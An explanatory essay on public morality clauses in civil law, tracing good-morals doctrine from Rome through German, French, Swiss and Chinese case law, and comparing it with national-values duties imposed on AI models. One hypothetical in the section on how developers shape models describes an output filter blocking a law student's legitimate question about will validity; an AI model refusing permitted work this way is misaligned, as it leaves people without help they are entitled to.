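# Public morality clauses in law and the alignment of AI models to national values

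## What is a public morality clause, and what would one ask of an AI model?

A public morality clause is a provision, usually in a country's civil code, under which courts refuse legal effect to private arrangements, such as contracts, gifts and wills, that offend accepted morality. The German, French and Chinese codes all contain such a clause, but none specifies what morality requires, so judges decide that case by case. Some states now use similarly open language to require that artificial intelligence (AI) models conform to national values. China does so most explicitly, and Russia has done so since 2026. Regulators have only a few years of experience with AI, and they can draw on the courts' two centuries of practice with morality clauses only to the extent that the new rules resemble the old clauses.

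### Civil law and the general clause

Lawyers use "civil law" in two senses. It can mean private law, the rules on contracts, property, family and inheritance that apply between one person and another. It can also mean a family of legal systems. These systems typically draw largely on Roman law, give precedence to written law and have systematically codified their general law, according to JuriGlobe's *Civil law Systems and Mixed Systems with a Civil law Tradition*. That list, which the University of Ottawa maintains, includes Germany, France and Russia, and classifies China as a mixture of civil and customary law. The main alternative is the common law of England and the United States, where earlier judgments bind later courts. In Germany, statute is the primary source of law, and a court generally need not follow a higher court's decision in an earlier case, though in practice it usually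 does, as GlobaLex's *Legal Research in Germany Between Print and Electronic Media* explains.

Even in a system built on written law, some of the most important provisions are general clauses, which are deliberately open provisions whose content judges supply case by case. Examples include "good faith" and "good morals". De Vries (2022), in *Invalidity Rules in the German Civil Code*, describes such clauses as references to moral, political or economic values outside the law. Deli (2009), in *Dogmatic, Historical and Comparative Analysis of General Clauses*, adds that their meaning depends on the surrounding statutes as well as on social values, so a change in either can alter what a clause requires while its wording stays the same.

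Department of Justice Canada's *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code*, an English version of a speech given on 21 January 1801, explains why a legislator might leave a standard undefined. Portalis, Tronchet and colleagues, who drafted the French code that became law three years later, argued that foreseeing everything is "a goal impossible to attain". Thousands of unexpected questions come before the judge as soon as a code is finished, they said, because laws stay as written while people's lives keep changing. They concluded that the legislator should set down general maxims and leave the rest to custom, scholars and the courts. They also thought this was safer, because a higher court can overturn a judge and the state can prosecute one who abuses the office, whereas a legislator who decided individual disputes would answer to nobody and would always be making law after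 the fact.

Under article 4 of Legifrance's *Code civil* (2020), a French judge who refuses to decide a case because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. Article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case, so a decision may settle only the dispute at hand.

The German drafters were more nervous. In the commentary to their 1888 draft, which de Vries quotes, they conceded that the good morals provision gave judges a "leeway as is hitherto unknown in large areas of law". They expected some mistakes and relied on the conscientiousness of the German judiciary to keep them few. They had to trust the judges because the clause's wording restrains them very little. Legal scholars have not found a substitute for that trust. Auer (2005), in *Materialisierung, Flexibilisierung, Richterfreiheit*, argues that the usual methods of jurisprudence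 cannot, on their own, give a rational account of how general clauses work in adjudication.

### From the Roman censor to the modern codes

In the Roman republic, the censor, a senior magistrate, at first supervised morals. *Protivnost moralu (contra bonos mores) kao razlog nevaljanosti ugovora* (Rodin, 2013) lists what the censor punished: cruelty to children or slaves, divorce on trivial grounds, showy luxury, bribery, and evasion of military service. He could expel a man from the senate or take away a knight's horse. The mark of disgrace probably lasted until the next censor took office and decided whether to keep it. By the end of the second century BC, most of this supervision had passed to the praetor, the magistrate in charge of justice, who worked through lawsuits and defences to lawsuits. Under the praetor, *contra bonos mores*, "against good morals", became a legal term.

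The earliest surviving texts that apply a public morality standard to agreements date from the second century AD. *Immoral Contracts in Europe* (Colombi Ciacchi, 2020) collects the examples. The jurists Gaius and Julian held that an instruction to steal something or insult somebody created no obligation, and neither did a promise to pay a penalty for failing to name a certain person as heir. Wills produced more cases than contracts. Early in the third century, the jurist Paul reported conditions that a testator could not validly attach to a legacy, including that the heir not marry, not have children, leave a father in captivity, or walk about in public dressed as a ghost.

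Papinian, another jurist of the period, defined an act as immoral if it offends *pietas* (duty and affection towards the gods and close relatives), *existimatio* (the esteem a person enjoys in society) or *verecundia* (the sense of shame). Deli and Rodin both credit him with turning a list of examples into a general clause. Immoral transactions were void, though Rodin notes that in classical law this applied outright only if the promised act was itself immoral. If only its purpose was immoral, the praetor gave the defendant a defence against the claim. The emperor Justinian's sixth-century compilation preserved these texts. European courts and scholars used it for hundreds of years, and the drafters of the modern codes took the principle from it.

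The meaning of "good morals" changed over time. On Deli's account, the phrase first stood for the values of the patricians, Rome's hereditary upper class. Medieval jurists understood it as part of an absolute Christian order, and in modern France and Germany it again served to secure the position of a privileged class. This account is sweeping, but it fits a phrase whose wording has changed little in some eighteen centuries.

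The modern versions are short:

- **France.** Under article 6, in the original wording that Criminocorpus' *Code civil* (2023) reproduces, private agreements cannot set aside laws that concern "l'ordre public et les bonnes mœurs", public order and good morals.
- **Germany.** Section 138, in force since 1900, makes void any legal transaction that goes "gegen die guten Sitten", against good morals. The Justice Ministry's English translation has "contrary to public policy", so a reader who relies on it may not notice that the provision concerns morality at all.
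- **China.** Article 153 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, makes void a civil juristic act that "offends the public order or good morals" (*gongxu liangsu*). As Cheng (2026), in *Invalidating Civil Juristic Acts*, explains, the article covers both concepts, and a violation deprives the act of legal effect.

Public order, the companion term in the French and Chinese texts, means the basic principles of a state's legal, political and economic order, which private agreements may not override. A contract to rig a public tender violates public order, while the standard example of an offence against good morals is a contract for sexual services. The boundary between the two is blurred, and French law has partly stopped distinguishing them. Article 1102, introduced by the 2016 contract reform, limits freedom of contract by reference to public order alone (Dalloz Actualité, 2016), though Article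 6 still named good morals in 2020.

Some European countries largely do without the clause. English courts treat immorality as one heading of "public policy" and, according to Colombi Ciacchi, have applied it only in cases of sexual immorality. The Nordic countries' shared Contracts Act has a clause on good faith but none on good morals, though Danish and Norwegian law have a good morals clause elsewhere. Swedish contributors to the same volume connect the clause's absence with a school of thought, influential since the early twentieth century, which holds that law is not part of morals.

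### What the law uses morality for

The best-known use of a public morality clause is to void private acts. The state withholds the help of its courts, but it does not punish the parties or stop them from carrying out their bargain if both still wish to.

Courts also use morality to screen custom. A custom clause lets them apply established custom where statute is silent, usually on condition that the custom is not immoral. Article 10 of the Chinese code, in the translation by China Justice Observer (2020), allows courts to apply custom "provided that public order and good morals may not be offended". The French drafters similarly wrote that laws should respect common practices "when such practices are not vices", in Department of Justice Canada's translation. This use of morality has wider effects than a ruling on a single contract, because a custom that courts accept can govern people who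 never agreed to it.

Finally, governments cite morality to justify limits on rights. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict free expression for several aims, including "the protection of health or morals", if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. In these cases the state has acted against a person and must defend its action, whereas in a dispute over a contract or a custom, a judge decides between private parties and the government need not take part.

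### How developers shape a model's behaviour

The AI rules mainly concern generative models, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to produce a probable continuation of a given text. Developers and operators can influence its output at several points.

Training begins with an enormous collection of text. A training program repeatedly has the model predict the next fragment of a passage, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The model becomes likely to repeat opinions that are common in the data, although nobody wrote them in as rules. A model trained mostly on text from one country or in one language will tend to reproduce the assumptions of the people who wrote that text.

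Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training. People or other models write sample answers or rank the model's own, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, including what it declines to do.

The remaining tools do not change the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions, such as to answer only questions about tax, that the operator places before the user's message. The operator can rewrite it in minutes, but the model may not follow it every time. An output filter is separate software that checks an answer and can block or replace it before the user sees it. A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Fine-tuning, a system prompt or a filter can each produce one, and the user often cannot tell which did.

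Suppose a man asks a chatbot to draft a will under which his daughter loses her inheritance if she marries, much like the condition Paul rejected. A model with no relevant fine-tuning may write the clause without comment. After fine-tuning on lawyers' answers, it might write the clause and warn that a court could strike it out. The system prompt could include an instruction to apply a particular country's law. A filter for attacks on marriage might block both the draft and a law student's question about whether such wills are valid.

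"Value alignment" is the effort to make an AI system behave in accordance with human values or intentions. The term doesn't specify whose values, and the developer, the paying customer, the user and the wider society may want different things. A national-values duty settles the question in favour of the state by legally requiring a model or its outputs to conform to values the state declares to be its own.

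### Refusing enforcement and imposing a duty

The same will shows how much such a duty differs from the classic clause. Under a good morals clause, the father can write the condition, and a court considers it only if somebody contests the will after his death. The judge then hears both sides and refuses to enforce the condition if it is immoral. The ruling settles the affairs of one family, and the father was free to think what he liked about marriage.

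The wording of the codes fits this modest role. The French, German and Chinese provisions are all negative. They invalidate what offends public morality and leave everything else unaffected. Legislators can also write positive duties. Article 9 of the Chinese code, for example, requires people to conduct civil activities in a way that helps conserve resources and protect the environment. The morality provisions do not similarly require people to promote virtue, which is consistent with the French drafters' view that laws have more to do with the good of society than with anyone's moral perfection.

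A national-values duty falls on the developer before any dispute arises and covers answers to everyone who uses the model. A legislator can prohibit the model from producing certain content or require its answers to reflect certain values. The prohibition is closer to a good morals clause. The requirement has no equivalent there, since no court applying section 138 has to ask whether a contract promotes good morals. The duty can apply either to the model's outputs or to the model itself. A developer may be able to meet a rule about outputs with a filter, while a rule about the model affects how it is trained. In either case, the developer has to turn an open standard into a general policy in advance, which article 5 forbids French judges to do.

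The Roman censor is perhaps a closer ancestor than the praetor, because he supervised conduct in general and acted against the person, while the praetor dealt with claims that people brought. But the censor, too, judged what people had already done.

De Vries cites the American judge Richard Posner's comparison of regulation and litigation. Regulation tends to act beforehand, through precise rules that experts design and public bodies enforce, while litigation tends to act afterwards, through broad standards that generalist judges apply, often because a private party has sued. A national-values duty applies beforehand and is enforced by public bodies, like regulation, but its wording is as broad as the standards used in litigation. A contract lawyer who wants to know what "good morals" means can read a century of judgments, whereas a developer facing a new values rule has no comparable body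 of decisions about models.

The French drafters would have seen a difficulty here. They defended open standards in civil matters because a dispute between two citizens must be settled somehow, and a judge's sense of fairness is better than leaving them to fight it out. In criminal matters, which set the citizen against the state, Portalis and colleagues insisted on "specific laws and no jurisprudence", so that nobody would be punished for breaking a rule that did not exist when they acted. A dispute over a model's values also sets a private party against the state, so the need to settle a quarrel between citizens does not justify an open standard. The argument for specific laws applies only in part, because a regulator who withholds a licence is not a criminal court, and administrative law contains many loosely worded duties. It becomes stronger as the penalty becomes more severe, and is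 strongest where a developer could be prosecuted for an answer that no published rule had prohibited.

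## How do courts decide what good morals require?

To decide what good morals require, German judges have looked to public opinion, earlier decisions on similar facts and the constitution. One kind of dispute shows their methods especially well because it recurred throughout the twentieth century. A married man leaves his money to his lover, and his family asks the court to declare the will void. German and French courts once struck down many such wills but now uphold almost all of them, although the wording of the clauses has not changed.

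### The decency formula

Since 1901, German courts have held a transaction immoral when it offends the "sense of decency of all fair and just thinkers", in de Vries's translation. Lawyers call this test the decency formula. Judges who apply it consider the whole transaction, including its content, purpose and motive.

With this formula, judges turn a moral question into an apparently factual one about what decent people think. Humm's comparative study of offensive wills, *Testierfreiheit und Werteordnung* (2022), gives an example from the late 1920s. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court until 1945, considered a will that reduced a child's inheritance to benefit the testator's lover. The court declared that, according to the prevailing consciousness of the people, this conflicted with the decency of fair and just thinkers.

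De Vries reports that critics call the formula "pseudo-empirical" because judges imagine a decent person and decide what that person would think, rather than asking the public. A survey would not solve the problem, because the formula counts only the opinions of those who think fairly and justly, and somebody would still have to decide who they are.

Haberstumpf (1976), in *Die Formel vom Anstandsgefühl aller billig und gerecht Denkenden in der Rechtsprechung*, examined how the Bundesgerichtshof, West Germany's highest civil court, used the formula. Haberstumpf asked whether a court could deduce its rulings from the formula, as it can from an ordinary statute. For that, the formula would need a descriptive meaning, so that one could establish whether a case met it, and the legislature would need to have fixed that meaning before any court applied it.

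Neither condition held in the judgments Haberstumpf examined, which included a 1956 decision on a will in favour of a lover. The judges sometimes took their standard from the legal system as a whole, sometimes from shared values, and sometimes from observable social norms. These sources can conflict, the court did not rank them, and each is vague and incomplete. Haberstumpf concluded that the formula was empty. The judges chose a standard by their own sense of justice and assumed that the rest of the community would share it. This risked making the prejudices of one social class, such as the upper middle class, law for everyone. Haberstumpf picked the judgments arbitrarily, so they cannot show how often this happened, but even a few inconsistent decisions show that the formula did not bind the court.

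Haberstumpf did not want judges to suppress their sense of justice, and compared its role to that of observation in the sciences. On this view, a general value judgment resembles a hypothesis. A judge can compare it with rival principles, test it on real or imagined cases, and ask how society would change if courts followed it. For example, a judge who starts from the principle that gifts to a lover are immoral might narrow it after considering the case of a man who provides for the mother of his four sons.

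### Case groups

Judges made the clause more predictable by sorting decisions on similar facts into case groups, from which lawyers can derive a narrower test than the decency formula. De Vries notes that German judges were already grouping cases this way before the First World War.

Usury, or lending on extortionate terms, is among the oldest groups of cases. According to the legal scholar Luig, whom de Vries cites, Germany had no limits on interest between 1867 and 1880, and the courts accepted very high rates only because they had no legal authority to refuse them. Parliament passed a new usury law in 1880. In 1890, the Reichsgericht described a loan as immoral when the lender exploited another person's need and charged so much in interest and commission that these charges were no longer payment for the use of the capital or for the lender's effort and risk.

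The Civil Code then gave usury its own paragraph in section 138. A transaction is void if one party exploits the other's predicament, inexperience, lack of sound judgment or considerable weakness of will to obtain a benefit clearly out of proportion to what it gives in return. A lender can check a loan against this test by comparing the interest rate with what others charge and finding out about the borrower's circumstances, whereas the decency formula alone would give the lender much less guidance.

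New facts may not fit any case group, and a group with a bad test will reliably produce bad results. Judges can also change the results without changing the test. Under the usury law, for example, courts shifted the burden of proof, which left them largely free to decide whether the two sides of a bargain were of equal value. After the Second World War, judges used the same technique on wills, with worse results.

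### Constitutional rights

West Germany's constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, gave judges a written list of values. Constitutional rights traditionally protect citizens from the state, so it was unclear whether they also affected disputes between private parties. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in the Lüth case of 1958 that they did.

Erich Lüth, the head of Hamburg's press office, called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic film *Jud Süß* under the Nazis. The film companies sued under section 826 of the Civil Code, which requires anyone who intentionally harms another person in a way that offends good morals to pay compensation. A Hamburg court ordered Lüth to stop, but the Constitutional Court overturned the order because the lower court had given too little weight to his freedom of expression.

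De Vries sets out the doctrine that the Constitutional Court built on this decision. The rights in the Basic Law express basic decisions for every area of law, and they affect private law mainly through general clauses. Civil courts must therefore use these rights as guidelines when they decide what good morals or good faith require. A court that neglects this duty, and rules against a party as a result, itself violates that party's rights.

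In 1993 the Constitutional Court applied the doctrine to bank guarantees. A young woman with a low income had guaranteed her father's business debts, and the Bundesgerichtshof had enforced the guarantee. The Constitutional Court disagreed and required civil courts to review the content of a contract that places an unusually heavy burden on one side and results from structurally unequal bargaining power.

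Judges could reach such a result without a constitution. De Vries mentions a 1910 case in which the Dresden appeal court held that a guarantee offended good morals. A young woman on a low income, who still lived with her parents, had guaranteed a loan they were due to repay, and in return the lender gave them eight more days. Planck, an early commentator on the Civil Code, had written in 1903 that a transaction always violates morality if it violates the great principles of modern law, such as personal freedom and freedom of conscience. After 1949, however, civil judges had a duty to consider such principles, and a guarantor who lost could complain to another court.

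Courts also have to use judgment when they apply the constitution. The right at issue in 1993 was private autonomy, the freedom to arrange one's own affairs. A bank can invoke this right to enforce a signed contract, and the guarantor can invoke it by arguing that she never had a real choice. The Basic Law protects both claims, so a judge has to decide when bargaining power is so unequal that the guarantor's claim outweighs the bank's.

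Since the 1950s, German courts have used a newer definition, under which a transaction is immoral if it is incompatible with the fundamental values of the legal and moral order. This seems to rely less on public opinion than the old formula, and it directs judges towards the constitution. But it still refers to a moral order as well as a legal one, and courts continued to use the old formula alongside it.

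Other countries have used this method less. Colombi Ciacchi has argued that European states divide on it according to their history. Countries that became totalitarian in the twentieth century, such as Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland, treat the effect of fundamental rights on private disputes in broadly the same way. France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg treat it very differently. The French decisions on gifts to lovers fit this division because the judges based them on the Civil Code alone.

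### Wills for lovers in Germany

German law already had a fixed rule for relatives left out of a will. Under section 2303 of the Civil Code, children, parents and spouses can claim a compulsory share from the heir, paid in money and worth half of what they would have inherited without a will. The drafters considered this rule clear and practical. Relatives who wanted more had to argue that the will was void, usually under section 138.

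As Humm describes, courts in the early twentieth century looked mainly at a testator's motive for leaving a gift to his lover. The gift was immoral if he wanted to reward her for sex or encourage her to continue the relationship, but valid if he wanted to thank her for keeping house or helping him at work, or to make amends for a wrong he had done her. In a 1928 case, a dentist made his wife and daughters his heirs, left a legacy to his assistant, who was also his lover, and divided his practice between her and his younger daughter. The Reichsgericht upheld the legacy because he was grateful for her work as well as her affection. It struck down the gift of half the practice because the daughter would have had to work with a woman who had helped destroy the family's peace.

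If the motive had been decisive, it should not have mattered whether the testator was married, since an unmarried man can also pay for sex in his will. But the courts tended to assume that a married man's affair consisted of little but sex, while they accepted that an unmarried couple might share a true affection. In 1932 the Reichsgericht described one unmarried man's gift as thanks for a "community of life in a higher sense". Humm infers that the inquiry into motive concealed the judges' real reasons, which were a strict sexual morality, a wish to protect marriage and a belief that property belongs in the family. The lawyer Georg Ruß objected at the time that if the legislature had wanted a wife to have more than her compulsory share, it could have said so.

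National Socialist law partly replaced this approach for a time, but the courts then returned to the motive test and made it harsher. In 1948 the Supreme Court for the British Zone said that a man who lives with a woman outside marriage generally gives her presents in return for sex, and that the same must be true of what he leaves her in his will. The lover therefore had to prove that the man had another motive, although under the ordinary rules the family should have had to prove that the will was immoral. The Bundesgerichtshof adopted this presumption and denied that it had reversed the burden of proof, since the family still had to prove the affair. But families could usually do that easily, and few lovers managed the harder task of proving a dead man's motives.

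The strictest decision, from 1968, concerned the will of an unmarried man. He had made his sister his heir and left 20,000 marks and some belongings to a married woman who had kept house for him and looked after him. She said that her marriage existed only on paper and that her husband had agreed to her freedom. The Bundesgerichtshof held that neither point helped her, because marriage was an institution in the public interest, without which a civilised state was unthinkable, and not a private matter for the spouses. The court also refused to count human attachment and mutual understanding as respectable motives in their own right. The weekly newspaper *Die Zeit* called the decision foolish and presumptuous, and legal scholars attacked it for ignoring efforts to reform family law.

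A year later, the court heard the case of a man with four sons by his lover and seven children by his wife. He left the lover his sole heir and his family only their compulsory shares, which together came to half the value of the estate. The lower court found that he mainly wanted to provide for the mother of his sons, so the usual presumption did not apply. The Bundesgerichtshof still declared half of the will void and made the wife and her children co-heirs of that half. They received roughly the same value as before, but were spared having to ask the lover for it, which the judges thought humiliating.

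The appeal court in Berlin had openly rejected the presumption in 1968 and referred the matter to the Bundesgerichtshof, which answered in 1970. This time its judges began from the freedom to make a will. They said that section 138 was not meant to punish immoral behaviour, and that a court should respect a testator's wishes even if his motive deserved no particular respect. They added that a long relationship usually involves more than sex. The family would again have to prove that the will was immoral. The court cited its own earlier judgments to show that this had always been the law.

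The testator had left everything to his lover, but despite its generous reasoning, the court let her keep only the quarter that his siblings would otherwise have inherited. It held the will void for his wife's three quarters. The Bundesgerichtshof did not say until 1982 that judges should invoke section 138 against a will only in especially striking exceptional cases, and should not correct a will according to their own ideas of justice. In theory, a purely sexual motive can still make a will immoral, but the family now has to prove that motive, and Humm thinks this will hardly ever be possible.

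### Gifts to lovers in France and Switzerland

French courts long distinguished between motives in much the same way. They upheld gifts that fulfilled a moral duty, such as support for a partner with a child, and annulled those meant only to keep an extramarital relationship going. They relied on the doctrine of "cause", the reason for a contract or gift, which under article 1133 of the Civil Code could not offend good morals.

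In March 1989 a man disinherited his wife and left 500,000 francs to another woman. He died in October, and his adopted son challenged the legacy. The Paris appeal court annulled the legacy because the man had made it only to continue an affair that was still very recent. On 3 February 1999 the Cour de cassation (1999), France's highest civil court, set this decision aside, ruling that a gift does not offend good morals even if the giver intends it to maintain an adulterous relationship.

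The next case to reach the court's full bench concerned a man of 95, married since 1922, who left his whole estate to a woman 64 years younger. The evidence included a letter in which he complained that she had told him "no money, no love". The Paris appeal court found that the legacy was simply payment for her favours and annulled it, even though the Cour de cassation had already quashed an earlier decision in the same case. On 29 October 2004 the Cour de cassation (2004) quashed this decision too. It held that a gift made in connection with an adulterous relationship is not void for immorality, and sent the case to the appeal court in Versailles.

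The French court went further than the German one. The Bundesgerichtshof made a bad motive hard to prove, while the Cour de cassation decided that the motive which had troubled earlier judges was not a ground for annulment. The French rule is easier to apply, because judges do not have to work out what a dead man felt. It also means that a wife cannot rely on the good morals clause even when the lover really was after the money.

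In *BGE 109 II 15*, Switzerland's highest court, the Bundesgericht, looked instead at the effect of the gift on the person who receives it. A legacy to a lover is not immoral if it could not have influenced her behaviour, for instance because she learned of it only after the testator's death. Oddly, this means the legacy is more likely to be upheld if the man keeps it secret from his lover, but the test gives the court something more tangible to examine than his state of mind. Courts in three neighbouring countries with similar clauses therefore applied different tests to much the same gift. A Chinese court later voided a will of this kind that French judges would probably have upheld.

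France removed "bonnes mœurs" (good morals) from its rules on the validity of contracts in 2016, along with the doctrine of cause. The Cour de cassation had already ended one of the phrase's best-known uses, so the reform partly confirmed what judges had done. Judges still have discretion because a contract's terms and purpose must not violate public order, which is also an open standard. A judge who finds a contract intolerable can try to invalidate it on that ground.

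### Prostitution contracts in Germany

German courts long treated the agreement between a prostitute and a client as immoral and void, so she could not sue for her fee. They were more lenient about related contracts. In *BGH NJW 1970, 1179* (1970), the Bundesgerichtshof heard a dispute between a mother and daughter over the income from a house whose rooms they let to prostitutes. The mother wanted 21,000 marks. If letting the rooms was immoral, the agreement to share the income might also be void.

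The criminal law already allowed people to provide accommodation to prostitutes over eighteen. The judges did not think this alone made the leases valid, because something can be immoral in civil law even if the authorities tolerate it. But they reasoned that the criminal exemption would achieve little if landlords and tenants could not make valid contracts. Without secure rooms, prostitutes would end up on the street or in places that nobody could supervise. The leases were therefore valid, provided that the landlord did not exploit the women through the rent, or recruit or encourage them into prostitution. The same applied to the agreement between mother and daughter.

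The court reasoned quite differently here than in the 1968 case on the will, although it decided the two within about two years of each other. In the prostitution case, the judges asked what would happen if they refused to enforce the leases. This check, one of several that Haberstumpf later recommended, let them uphold the contracts without approving of prostitution. In the 1968 case, they had concentrated on the motives they inferred from the testator's relationship and on the dignity of marriage.

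The legislature made agreed payments for sex enforceable, which the courts had avoided doing. Under the Prostitution Act of 2001, in force since January 2002, an enforceable claim to the fee arises once the sexual act has taken place, but the client gains no right to demand sex. The legislature left section 138 unchanged and made a specific rule for this type of contract, which judges had to follow whatever they thought decent people believed.

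### Did the courts lead or follow?

In its decisions on wills, Germany's highest court, the Bundesgerichtshof, at first resisted social change and later followed it. Reform of family law was already under discussion when the court gave its 1968 decision, and West Germany decriminalised adultery the next year. The court abandoned its old approach after newspapers, scholars and the appeal court in Berlin had criticised it.

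In France the appeal judges in Paris resisted, and the highest court, the Cour de cassation, had to overrule them repeatedly. It led the lower courts but was hardly ahead of French society, since adultery had ceased to be a crime in 1975. In Germany, by contrast, parliament made the decisive change on usury in 1880 and on payment for sex in 2001. On family guarantees, the Dresden court protected a young woman in 1910, eighty-three years before the Constitutional Court required judges to consider doing so.

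These examples show how courts can abandon a mistaken reading of good morals, but not that judges are generally ahead of society or behind it. The Berlin judges could put their objection to the Bundesgerichtshof, and the woman the old man had named as his heir could appeal all the way to the full bench. Published reasons also helped, because scholars could see from them that the German courts were presuming a sexual motive rather than finding one.

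### The case for and against open clauses

The French drafters valued open standards because judges could apply them to circumstances legislators had not foreseen. *Interpretation of the General Clauses ‘Public Policy’ and ‘Good Morals’* goes further and treats such clauses as vehicles for social justice, especially in contract law. On this view, ordinary methods of interpreting statutes do not suit them. A judge who applies an open clause gives it specific content for the case at hand ("concretization") more than they discover an existing meaning. The argument starts from the premise that this serves social justice, which needs support from actual decisions. The guarantee cases provide some, since it would be hard to list in advance every way a bank might take advantage of a borrower's family.

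The most obvious problem is that the outcomes are hard to predict. In 1955 the Bundesgerichtshof limited a lover to a third of an estate, so that she would not do better than the testator's two children. In the 1969 case, with eleven children on the two sides, another lover kept half. The legal commentator Gerhard Otte found the two results so different that they seemed almost arbitrary. Thilo Ramm, another critic, wrote that the judges had invented a third kind of succession, in addition to succession by will and by statute, and had placed it above wills.

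A change for the better also surprises people. The elderly Frenchman made his will in 1990 and could not have known how the Cour de cassation would rule in 1999 and 2004. The French drafters had feared that legislators would make retroactive law, and judges do so whenever they give an old clause a new meaning. Testators are in a particularly bad position, because by the time the court rules, it is too late for them to write another will.

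The second criticism is that judges enforce their own morality. The 1968 decision is good evidence for this, because the court dismissed the married couple's views and gave its own account of what marriage was for. The 1982 warning against judges' private ideas of justice was an admission that the danger was real, but such a warning works only if judges follow it. The wording of section 138 had not stopped the court from imposing its own view in 1968, and it would not have stopped a later court from returning to the old approach.

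Auer argues that precise rules are arbitrary in their own way, because a judge who applies them mechanically may treat unlike cases alike and hide the real reasons for the result. Open standards let a judge do justice in the individual case, but they bring uncertainty and a different kind of arbitrariness. Auer regards the conflict between rules and standards as permanent, with the balance shifting from one period to another.

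The German cases suggest that an open clause is most useful where the legislature has not already settled the question. For disinherited relatives, the legislature had weighed the testator's freedom against the family's interests and fixed the compulsory share. Judges who used section 138 to give the family more were reconsidering that decision, and in 1982 the Bundesgerichtshof largely returned to the statutory rule. No comparable rule existed for relatives who guaranteed a bank loan, so a judge who refused to apply the clause would have left a young woman with a debt she might never be able to repay.

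## When do courts accept custom as law, and when do they reject it as immoral?

Before a court applies a custom under a custom clause, someone usually has to prove that people follow it. The judge then decides whether the custom offends good morals, as in a dispute over a contract or a will.

### Custom and statute

Civil lawyers sort customs by their relation to statute. A custom in accordance with statute (*secundum legem*) has force because a statute refers to it. For example, Colombia's Civil Code makes tenants pay for the repairs that the custom of the country assigns to them, as the Constitutional Court notes in *Sentencia No. C-224/94* (1994, reporting judge Jorge Arango Mejía). A custom beyond statute (*praeter legem*) covers a matter that no statute covers. A custom against statute (*contra legem*) contradicts a statute or consists simply of everyone ignoring that statute.

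Custom clauses mostly apply to gaps in statutes, and many legal systems do not let custom override a statute. Colombia's code rules this out however old and widespread the practice may be. The court conceded that this can have silly results, quoting the French jurist Josserand's observation that smokers in France were still breaking an ordinance of 1634 because nobody had repealed it. Some systems are stricter. Macau accepts custom only where a statute refers to it, according to Pratt (2025), in *Good Custom in China*, and Poland's constitution does not recognise custom as a source of law, according to von Bar (2026), in *The Civil Law's Common Law*.

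A custom in the strict sense exists when people regularly do something and believe they are bound to do it. Von Bar's example is the horse trade in a rural part of northern Germany, where a purchase becomes binding only with a handshake. A party can prove such a custom by calling horse traders as witnesses.

German courts also use the term "customary law" for some judge-made rules. In 1911 the Reichsgericht held, in a case about an accident in a department store, that people who are about to make a contract already owe each other certain duties. In 1979 the Bundesgerichtshof described these duties as customary law. But von Bar points out that no group of traders had been following them before 1911. Judges created the rule for the whole of Germany and then cited one another's decisions. Nobody could have proved it as a fact, and von Bar would call it a German version of common law.

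### Proving a custom in mainland China

Under article 10 of the Chinese code, custom only fills gaps in statute. In *习惯作为法源*, a study of the same provision in an earlier statute, Lei (雷) argues that custom in this sense has persuasive authority but is not law in its own right, and that judges may rely on it only because the legislature lets them.

The code does not define custom. The Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) defines it in an official interpretation that took effect in March 2022, *关于适用《中华人民共和国民法典》总则编若干问题的解释* (2022), as the folk customs and usual practices that ordinary people in a region or trade have long and generally observed in their civil dealings. A party who relies on a custom must produce evidence that it exists and of what it requires, though the court may investigate for itself if necessary. The judge then checks that the custom does not violate good morals or the core socialist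 values, a list of twelve values promoted by the Chinese Communist Party.

Pratt reads this definition as ending a debate among Chinese scholars by treating custom as a fact, so a party does not have to show that it has already become customary law. This makes the first step easier because practice alone is enough, but each new litigant has to prove the custom again rather than rely on an earlier judgment.

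Communist courts were deciding which customs to accept long before the code existed. *根据地司法对风俗习惯的甄别、援用及其逻辑* (Li 李, 2024) describes how judges in the party's revolutionary base areas applied some local customs as grounds for judgment, used others to help establish facts or weigh competing values, and rejected the rest. They considered both the need to reform old habits and the burden this would place on society.

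Today's moral test gives courts similar discretion. The scholar Zhang, whom Pratt cites, describes it as a standard of goodness held by the general public. It excludes customs that are "feudal superstitions", breach the spirit of the law, do not help social stability or harmony, or damage the interests of the social group.

### The feng shui cases

Feng shui is a set of beliefs about how the position and form of buildings and graves affect people's fortunes. ASAA's *Feng Shui and the Everyday Politics of Chinese Rural Cemeteries* describes it in the Chinese countryside as "an everyday way of reasoning about vulnerability and continuity". Courts that exclude feudal superstition do not always exclude feng shui, and Pratt reports two cases with different outcomes.

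In *Cheng v Yang*, a contractor decorated a house with European-style lines that looked to the owner like a coffin. The court in Dongtai accepted feng shui as a good custom and reduced the contractor's fee. In *Li v Chen*, the court in Gulou did not accept feng shui as a reason to relocate a grave in a cemetery that held people of different religions.

Pratt concludes that a custom does not count as good merely because it is traditional, and that whether it does depends on the context. A builder who works on somebody's home can reasonably be expected to avoid shapes that the owner will find ominous, and the judge can reduce the bill without deciding whether a coffin-shaped line brings bad luck. Families who share a cemetery have no such agreement with one another, and some of them may not believe in feng shui. If this difference explains the rulings, the courts considered who would bear the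 burden of the custom as much as whether the belief was respectable, but two cases are too few to confirm it.

Many disputes never reach the moral question because the facts are too uncertain. *木工在房顶小便被扣3万元工钱* (Gao and Yan, 高 and 严), a newspaper report from November 2024, describes a quarrel in Nantong. A homeowner deducted 30,000 yuan from a builder's bill because his father said he had seen a carpenter urinating on the roof, which the homeowner believed had damaged the house's feng shui. The builder passed the loss on to a subcontractor, who took it out of the carpenter's wages. The carpenter denied it, there was no video, and the father was by then in hospital. A mediator at the court persuaded the subcontractor to pay the carpenter 27,000 yuan, which left him 3,000 short. Because the case was settled, no judge had to decide whether the custom was a good one.

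### Taiwan's deference to tradition

Taiwan's Civil Code has much the same custom clause, but custom faces different obstacles in Taiwan's courts. As Pratt explains, custom in Taiwan means customary law, a long-standing practice that ordinary people believe binds them. Other practices count only if a statute refers to them, as one does for trade customs on compound interest. Taiwan's Supreme Court has also repeatedly said that custom cannot override statute.

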